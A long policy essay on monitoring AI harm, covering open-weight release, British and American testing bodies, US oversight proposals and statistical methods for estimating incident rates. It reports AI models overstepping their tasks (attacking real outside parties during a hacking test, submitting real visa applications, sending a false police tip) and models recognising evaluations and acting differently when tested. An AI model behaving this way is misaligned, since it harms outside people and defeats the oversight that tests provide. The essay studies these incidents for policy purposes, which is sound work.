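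The four to seven months that open models take to catch up with closed ones is a short time for policy. The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology took about eight months from its first session to publication. A similar trial that began on the day a closed model came out would probably be published after an open model had caught up. Legislation usually takes longer. A monitoring body therefore has to decide how it would respond to a new ability before any model has it, or at the latest when the first closed model does.

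### The case for publishing

Defenders of open weights often start from the history of software. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and systems that the US military uses. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, recalls a 1980s belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules against them would hand leadership to other countries.

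The comparison with software has a weakness. Users can protect themselves from a flaw in open-source code by installing a fix, but fixing a model's safeguards doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who keeps the old version.

A better argument for open weights is that security teams can run a model on their own network, adapt it to their systems and use it to look for flaws without revealing them to an outside company. They also don't have to rely on a developer that might change its terms or refuse legitimate security work. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, restricting weights could slow law-abiding defenders more than criminals.

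Open weights also make some kinds of monitoring easier. Anyone can test an open model, including its internal workings, and repeat the test years later on the same version. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the company allows, and the company can change the model between tests. A monitoring body therefore has better evidence of an open model's capabilities, though less evidence of how people use it.

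The missing usage data would show benefits as well as harms. Nobody counts the clinics that run an open model because they can't send patient records abroad, or the students who use one in a language that large companies ignore. A monitoring body that assumed the worst about misuse because it lacked data, but made no allowance for these uses, would bias its estimate against open models.

### The case for holding back

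The best argument against immediate release is that it gives everyone access at once and can't be undone. A company that discovers misuse of a closed model can suspend accounts, strengthen filters or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a safeguard after people have downloaded the weights. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model helped with hacking without refusing, so users would not have needed to remove any safeguards.

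The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that open models should face stricter limits than closed ones. An ability that is acceptable behind a company's controls may be unacceptable without them, so the threshold for concern should be lower. This recommendation has some weight because Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and has a commercial interest in publishing weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The framework doesn't say how much lower the threshold should be, and it accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk.

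Much of the disagreement is about NTIA's third condition. Suppose that an open model as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 is already public, and a developer wants to publish the weights of one as good as Mythos Preview. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, the first model adds $111.8 billion a year in harm compared with a world without AI, and the second would add $135.8 billion. The right figure for deciding about this release is the $24 billion increase over what criminals can already download, although such increases can add up over many releases.

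By the same calculation, vetting users of the stronger model with identity checks would prevent most of the $24 billion but none of the $111.8 billion, and only until somebody published an equivalent model. When that happens depends partly on other governments. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included a ban on public release. If China chose a ban, the lag before an equivalent was published would probably grow, and vetting in other countries would be worth more.

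Developers also have options between closed and open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models in tiers, and Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened it to more people through an interface, and held back the full weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. Such a delay postpones the benefits by weeks or months, but it gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer collect usage data while every request still passes through its own computers.

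## The British and American government testing bodies

Holding back a model's weights for a few months is most useful if somebody tests the model in the meantime. Britain and the United States each have a government body that does this. Both began as AI safety institutes. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

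| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A directorate of the science ministry | A unit of the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to models before release | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Power to compel | None | None |
| Publication | Frequent, sometimes without naming the developer | Stopped by August 2026 |
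| Who can overrule it | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary and, in practice, the White House |

An Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Legally, the two bodies are much alike, since each belongs to a government department and depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind, for example, is based on a memorandum of understanding. Legal form therefore can't explain why one body publishes so much more than the other. Money and political treatment are likelier reasons.

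### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes most of its public findings on its own website, as blog posts, technical reports and a regular review of trends. Others appear in journals, including its large study of how chatbots persuade people, which was published in *Science*. Because AISI is part of a ministry, its staff can also share results with officials that AISI can't make public.

Some of AISI's work goes beyond testing models. For example, it has studied 177,000 tools that AI agents can use. These tools give some idea of what people are building agents to do, which can't be learned from testing the model alone.

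AISI is also open about its own mistakes. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a hacking test. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in such tests, and the safeguards that limit hacking in Anthropic's public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected outside people or organisations. It even attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

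AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Three weeks later, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour.

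Outsiders can see from the figure of 9 in 43 how many runs went wrong and how many could have. OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent figure for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. However, AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so neither investigator was independent of the accident.

AISI also withholds some information. In December it reported results for a model code-named DERWENT without disclosing its developer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Such confidentiality is presumably one of the conditions for seeing models early. An anonymous result still helps to track how the technology is developing, but a hospital choosing between products can't use it.

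### Models that suspect a test

The December results concern how easily a monitor, often a second AI model, can catch an agent that misbehaves. AISI tracked this when testing models before release. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience.

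Evidence that models may recognize when they are being tested casts doubt on the tests. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. This awareness matters only if it changes what the model does, and a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing in it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore separates awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model were perfectly invariant, evaluators could trust the results even if it recognised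 every test.

The possible effect on an estimate is easy to work out. The rate of bad behaviour that evaluators observe is an average of two rates:

observed rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not suspicious)

Here a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no bad behaviour. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, all 1,000 runs count as evidence about ordinary use. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it does so in 96% of runs (a = 0.96), only the other 40 runs count.

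Anthropic also estimated how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal states and another model to judge the results. In 43% of its automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's tests differed from AISI's, and a changed choice isn't necessarily better behaviour, but the percentage is a useful middle case.

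| Assumption about suspicion | Runs that count | Highest true rate consistent with no failures in 1,000 runs (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes behaviour | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| It hides bad behaviour in 43% of runs | 570 | 0.5% |
| It hides bad behaviour in 96% of runs | 40 | 7.2% |

The same clean result could thus support an upper limit on the harm rate of 0.3% or one 24 times as high. Even the last row may be too optimistic, because it depends on the assumptions that the 40 unsuspicious runs resemble ordinary use and that a model which doesn't mention a test hasn't noticed one.

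Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of its own accident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

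That advice seems right, because the people in the original accident were real. It also means that nobody can correct test results simply by raising every estimate. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 shows awareness but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes its behaviour.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. If a model gets all the way through AISI's simulated company network, that shows it can do it, even if it suspected a test. Only failures are ambiguous, since the model might have held back.

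Evaluators could measure the effect by running several versions of the same scenario, some obviously artificial and some closely copied from real use. The difference in behaviour between versions would give at least a rough correction. To interpret that difference, they would want the model's written reasoning and, ideally, readings of its internal states, which customers using the public product normally can't get.

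### An accord, a task force and 20 visa applications

The White House began most of this autumn's new oversight arrangements in the United States, though it has so far relied almost entirely on voluntary commitments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late September 2026 | Six companies sign a safety accord with Trump |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| Second week of October | The task force demands immediate disclosure of incidents |
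| 15 October | It adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day period |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish voluntary practices for incidents |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |
| 31 December | Companies are to have hired an external auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies are to have minimum internal standards |
| 12 February | The 120 days end |

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord and agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

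CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the creation of a task force a few days later. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it got its first case almost at once. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

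The task force responded by telling AI companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not cite any new rule that a company would break.

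Requiring faster disclosure also addresses only part of the delay. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. The company took about two months to discover the incident and perhaps two weeks to report it. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the reporting delay, and a company could meet it while rarely looking for incidents. To reduce the longer delay, a government would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do during tests.

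### A channel for reports and a definition of a near miss

Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. It now has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) adds in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

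Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to design a channel through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. The channel is still only a plan, but it could collect the kind of incident data that a monitoring body needs.

The voluntary practices, which come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), are more developed. As Hoefer explains, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the controls that limit its task or preserve human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an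 attacker, such as someone who hid instructions to the agent in a web page.

The agencies define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They offer companies channels for sharing information about both incidents and near misses. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before resuming work.

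These definitions are much wider than those in the state laws on incident reporting, most of which require actual harm. The unauthorised internet access that preceded the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified under them. But a company can ignore the practices without penalty. Once Michael's channel opens, a company may also have two places to report the same event, which could produce duplicates like those in the public incident databases.

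### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed with the task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

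Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due. The companies write the standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor. In some early AI audits, this arrangement let the developer set the scope or veto publication.

A hired auditor could still be useful, because it could examine internal logs that no outsider currently sees and check whether the company counts incidents properly. But if its findings go only to the board, the accord may make the companies safer without giving monitoring bodies or anyone else better data.

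### CAISSI and the White House

While the task force was getting started, CAISSI, the government's own testing body, was losing some of its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run CAISSI. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

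The Associated Press reported in November that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

The body's new director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one had resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also acts as its director, and other staff have left. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it might test, had by then asked policymakers to give the body more money and support.

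The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. It did not explain why publication ended. Possible reasons include security, commercial confidentiality, a shortage of staff and political pressure, but outsiders cannot tell which apply.

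### Three bills for a stronger body

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would turn voluntary testing into a legal requirement. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
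|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, from both parties | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval to release a model | Evaluation, but no binding federal standards |

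Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, although it is still a discussion draft. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This would cover models nobody intends to sell, such as the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face breach. But the evaluators would also need to monitor the company's own tests, because the breach happened during one.

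Divided among the six companies that signed the accord, CAISI's present budget would come to about $1.7 million per company. That would not pay for many evaluators, because AI companies compete for the same specialists. Independent verification organisations could take on some of the work, but the law would then have to specify who chooses them and who pays them.

The MONITOR Act relies most on a single decision, because a developer would need approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, legislation would have some advantages even for the companies, since it can specify what evidence counts. An approval system also depends heavily on what passing a test shows about a model. If a model behaves well mainly when its inputs look like a test, a regulator could follow the law exactly and still approve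 a dangerous model.

Two of the bills deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act adds self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. A regulator that limits the speed of development needs month-to-month information from inside a company, such as how much computing power it uses and how much of the research its models do. Tests of finished models and reports of accidents provide little of this information.

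The SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Open models now match leading closed models in hacking after four to seven months, so by the time those measures started, anyone could probably download a model with the abilities that had prompted the law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

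### How close to the decision-makers?

There is a reasonable case for moving CAISSI closer to the White House. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might build a measurement office that decision-makers ignore. CAISSI could easily become one, since it has $10 million a year, an acting director, and a low position in a large department. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection might bring it more prominence and money.

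The critics fear that officials could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Both sides could be right, since the same change can make a body more influential and less candid. The main protection is publication of CAISSI's methods and results, which would let outside researchers notice when a conclusion didn't follow from the data, whoever its staff reported to. Without publication, even an honest finding gives the public little reassurance. The end of publication therefore seems more serious than the new reporting line.

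Britain's AISI supports this view, because it isn't independent in law either. It is part of a ministry, and a minister who disliked its findings could presumably order it to publish less. Its reputation depends on habit and on its government's tolerance, and both could change after an election. A statute could leave each body in its ministry but give it a director with a fixed term, a separate budget and a duty to publish, with a limited delay for details that would help attackers.

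Temporary secrecy makes sense for weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing the number of runs, the number of failures and the test conditions is seldom as dangerous as publishing those weaknesses, and this information is the most important for estimating expected harm.

### Testers and promoters

Trump has asked Clayton to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton also chairs the task force to which companies are supposed to report their failures. CAISSI's name combines "advancing innovation" with standards. AISI is part of a British ministry that is also responsible for helping the technology industry grow.

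The American nuclear industry once had a similar arrangement. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, in part because critics thought it neglected safety in favour of growth. Even an official acting in good faith has a reason to read an uncertain result favourably if their success depends on rapid adoption, and most results about AI harm are uncertain.

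Complete separation also has a disadvantage. Net expected harm depends on benefits as well as harms, and a body that looked only at accidents would have little reason to collect good data on benefits. The same analysts can estimate both, as long as nobody judges them by how much people use AI.

### Access that companies can withdraw

Voluntary access has let AISI test models before release and with their safeguards off, and work with Anthropic on an investigation that embarrassed both organizations. A company forced to give access might respond through its lawyers and do the minimum.

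A company that volunteers for testing decides which model to submit and when. The published results may therefore make the whole industry look safer than it is, as published crash rates probably do for robotaxis. The testers may also hesitate to publish bad news about a company whose next model they want to test. AISI's report on Mythos 5 suggests this hasn't stopped AISI so far, though outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish.

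A legal power would change this relationship even if the body seldom used it. The EU's AI Office already has one and has begun to use it. The wording of such a power matters a great deal, because if a law promised only "access to the model", a developer could hand over the public version with its filters on and its reasoning hidden. Evaluators would then have no good way to find out how much the model's behaviour depended on detecting that it was being evaluated.

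## Linking the four kinds of data in one estimate

A testing body learns how a model behaves in tests, but other organisations hold the records of who can access the model, how much people use it and what goes wrong. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments bring this information together.

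"The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI" calls for three kinds of information about systems already in use: which companies and sectors have built a model into their products, what people do with those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The paper uses "interconnected" to mean that a government should link these records to one another and then to a response, such as a new safeguard. It lists data that governments could request but doesn't explain how to turn the linked records into a rate of harm. The calculation is short, but its result depends heavily on the probability that an incident is reported, which is rarely known for AI.

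### Four records of one mistake

Suppose a hospital uses an app that summarises patients' notes, and a patient has an allergic reaction after one summary leaves out an allergy. The patient knows about the reaction. The hospital knows which summary the doctor read, and the app's maker knows what the doctor asked for. The cloud company that runs the model knows which version answered and how many other requests it handled that month. The company that trained the model may know none of this. Different companies can fill these roles. Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts, and Duolingo built an app on OpenAI's GPT-4. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, the host and the app's maker, so it could join most of the records by itself.

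An analyst needs at least four shared fields to connect an incident with the right amount of use.

| Field | What goes wrong without it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Faults in an old version count against a new one | Host |
| Release condition | Incidents from downloaded copies count against the public app | Developer and host |
| Sector | Millions of harmless chats hide a high rate in medicine | App maker |
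| Date | Incidents from one year are divided by use in another | Everyone, though often only the date of discovery |

The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) offers a reporting form that would supply much of this. The form requires the model's name and version, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The agency that receives the first report of an incident gives it a number so that later reports on the same incident can be attached to it. The form doesn't cover how much people used the system, so the host would have to supply that figure.

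A person harmed through an app often doesn't know which model the app uses. Ziosi and colleagues describe techniques that put an identifiable pattern into a model's output, which would let investigators trace the output to the model. Few companies have publicly committed to anything similar. Sidhu and colleagues read the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing problems in other companies' products back to the model.

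Existing databases are also hard to join. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed adding a database's name to each incident number so that separate databases could refer to the same event without confusion. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, still structured their data differently. Entries also don't always match one to one. The OECD monitor can split an event into several entries, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

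Linking the data is possible with enough work. *Whose Risks Count?* matched its incidents to the filings of American listed companies. It linked only the companies that provided or deployed each system, leaving out suppliers of components such as the underlying model. Including the suppliers made no difference to its conclusions about disclosure, but without them nobody can calculate a harm rate for a model.

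### What European law already supplies

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some of these records. The European Commission's *Article 72*, on monitoring after sale, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents.

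Together these duties could connect the app maker's records with the hospital's. But under Article 72, providers collect the data to check their own compliance and don't have to send it to a monitoring body. The article also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces, so it may not help to count facial recognition searches. And the logs could be gone before anyone notices a slow harm or sues over it.

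Most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems have also been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary of this summer's amendments by the law firm White & Case. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for companies' monitoring plans. If the template included the four fields in the table and a count of uses, records from different companies would be much easier to combine.

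### Illustration 1: unreported incidents

The overlap between developers' and victims' lists of break-ins could help to show how many were missing, and the same method works for incident databases. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents for a year, another lists 50, and 15 appear in both. The first database has caught 15 of the 50 incidents in the second, or 30%, so the estimated total is:

60 ÷ (15 ÷ 50) = 200

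Together, the databases hold 95 different incidents, so 105 are missing from both. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture because ecologists first used it to count animals. Because only 15 incidents appear in both databases, chance alone makes any total from about 150 to 300 plausible.

Matching errors matter just as much. If the analysts fail to match five of the shared incidents, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 300. If they wrongly treat five pairs of different incidents as the same, the estimate falls to 150.

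The calculation also assumes that the databases find incidents independently. Suppose instead that both rely on the same newspapers, which cover 200 of 2,000 incidents. If each database picked its entries from that coverage at random, the overlap would still be about 15 and the estimate would still be 200, but that is only the number of incidents the newspapers covered. The first database would have caught 3% of all incidents, not the 30% estimated from the overlap.

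Researchers have used the method on a similar problem outside AI. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) estimated how many people the American police killed in 2015. The researchers compared official death records with a list that the *Guardian* had compiled from news reports. They removed 60 cases from the *Guardian*'s list that didn't fit the official definition, then looked up the rest by name and year of birth in a national index of deaths and checked the date and state. This matched 91% of the cases.

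| Where the death appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Both lists | 487 |
| Newspaper's list only | 599 |
| Official records only | 36 |
| Neither (estimated) | 44 |
| **Total** | **1,166** |

The official records had correctly classified fewer than half of the deaths, often because the death certificate didn't mention the police. The comparison worked because the second list came from death certificates. Feldman and colleagues note that several news-based databases of police killings contain nearly identical cases. If they had compared two of those databases, they would have estimated that almost no deaths were missing.

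### A range instead of a single total

Feldman and colleagues' two lists weren't fully independent either, since journalists and coroners both depend on information from the police. When the same circumstances put a case on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. This often happens with serious incidents, which are more likely to reach every list. If companies instead report some AI incidents confidentially and journalists never hear about them, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

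Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, deal with this by giving a range. They used it to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. With two lists, the formula is:

missing from both = odds ratio × (only on the first × only on the second ÷ on both)

The odds ratio measures the dependence between the lists. It is 1 if they are independent, and 3 if being on one list triples the odds of being on the other. An analyst who doesn't know the exact value may still be able to justify limits for it. In the invented example, 45 incidents are only in the first database and 35 only in the second, which gives the following results.

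| Odds ratio | Missing from both | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 148 |
| 1 | 105 | 200 |
| 2 | 210 | 305 |
| 3 | 315 | 410 |

If the analyst thinks the odds ratio is between 1 and 3, and also allows for chance in the size of the overlap, the total could be from about 150 to 700. In the newspaper example, the odds ratio is about 18.

Dependence distorts the estimate much less when the lists overlap heavily. To test their estimate, Feldman and colleagues assumed the strongest dependence they could find in comparable research, which came from lists of killings in Syria and is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.5. Their total rose by only 6%, to 1,233. The same odds ratio would raise the estimate of 200 in the invented example by almost 80%. A monitoring body should therefore worry most about dependence when its sources share few cases, which is probably the usual situation for AI.

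No statistical test can show which odds ratio is right, because the answer depends on incidents that nobody recorded. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that models can fit the recorded cases equally well and still give completely different totals. It advises against publishing an estimate unless the analyst can justify an assumption from knowledge of how the lists were compiled. That advice seems right for two databases built from the same news, and the 95 known incidents can serve as a minimum.

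The amount of unrecorded harm also depends on both the number of unrecorded incidents and their severity. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both the unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them, since an unrecorded incident may differ in size from a recorded one. Similarly, if reporters mostly hear about the worst AI incidents, unrecorded ones would be less harmful on average than recorded ones.

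### Illustration 2: updating a harm rate

Now suppose that tests of a new model suggest 4 incidents per million sessions. The testers express their uncertainty about this figure as a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. They choose shape 2 and rate 0.5, which treats the tests as if they had seen 2 incidents in half a million real sessions. The 95% range is wide, from 0.5 to 11 per million.

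The model then goes on sale, and three incident reports arrive over 10 million sessions. The updated estimate adds the reports to the 2 incidents, and adds the sessions to the half million after multiplying them by the reporting probability:

incidents per million sessions = (2 + 3) ÷ (0.5 + 10 × reporting probability)

| Share of incidents reported | Estimate per million | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
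| 100% | 0.5 | 0.2–1.0 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.5–2.9 |
| 7.5% | 4.0 | 1.3–8.2 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 2.0–12.8 |

How three incident reports change the estimate depends on the share of incidents that get reported. If 30% are reported, the test results implied about 12 reports, so receiving only three lowers the estimate. If 3% are reported, the test results implied about one, so receiving three raises it. At 7.5%, three reports leave the estimate unchanged. For 100 million sessions a year, the updated estimate is about 140 incidents if 30% are reported and about 625 if 3% are.

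Evidence from medicine suggests that both shares are realistic. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors reported 4% of cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, and an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. The share can also change quickly. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of a rise in European reports to legal changes, after which patients and other non-professionals reported many more minor reactions. A monitoring body would therefore have to re-estimate the reporting probability after any new law on AI incidents.

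An analyst who can't choose between 30% and 3% can give each a 50% probability and combine them. The estimate is 4.4 per million, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 12. The range was 0.5 to 11 before the reports arrived, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from ten million sessions of use.

It would therefore be more useful to measure the reporting probability than to wait for more reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines. It compared the side effects people had reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those researchers found per 10,000 doses by actively following patients. A monitoring body could do the same by following up a random sample of sessions. If it found 5 incidents per million sessions where voluntary reports gave 0.3, the reporting probability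 would be 6%. Finding incidents this rare would require a sample of millions of sessions, so the body would do better to sample mainly from risky uses such as medical advice.

Access data show which sessions belong in the calculation. If the model's weights are public, people might run another 10 million sessions on their own machines. If the three reports came from all 20 million sessions and the reporting probability was 30%, the right estimate would be about 0.8 per million, but an analyst who counted only the hosted sessions would get 1.4.

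### Counting the same evidence twice

If the three incidents reach the monitoring body both as company reports and as news stories, and nobody links them, the analyst counts six. At a 30% reporting probability, the estimate rises from 1.4 to 2.3 per million. Giving each incident the same ID number in every source prevents this double counting.

Other kinds of double counting are harder to see. Evaluators often base tests on past accidents. If those accidents are also counted as incident reports, they affect the estimate twice. A company's statistic can enter a database as an "incident" and later seem to confirm that same statistic, as happened in the estimate of chatbot conversations about self-harm. Analysts can guard against this by recording where each source got its information. When two sources share an origin, the analyst should enter only one as evidence about the rate.

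If a single faulty update caused all three incidents, they are closer to one event than to three as evidence, and the ranges in the table are too narrow. The way incidents are counted can hide this dependence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many people it hit, and warns readers not to use its counts to estimate how common failures are.

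### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and silence

The most serious objection to linking the data is that it could let governments watch what people tell chatbots. Stein and Dunlop (2024) themselves argue in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of these conversations limits political freedom. But updating a harm rate requires only totals, such as the number of sessions by version, sector and month. Small totals can still identify people, so the body would have to merge or withhold them. Matching individual incidents requires more detail, and the American index of deaths is a useful precedent for this. Researchers submit names and receive causes of death, but Feldman and colleagues could not publish figures for every state and county.

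AI companies could object that revealing usage by sector would show competitors where to sell. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and it can legally compel businesses to answer surveys. AI companies could supply totals to a similar office on the same terms. Stein and colleagues warn against complete secrecy, because it has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. A sensible compromise would be to publish harm rates and keep each company's sales figures confidential.

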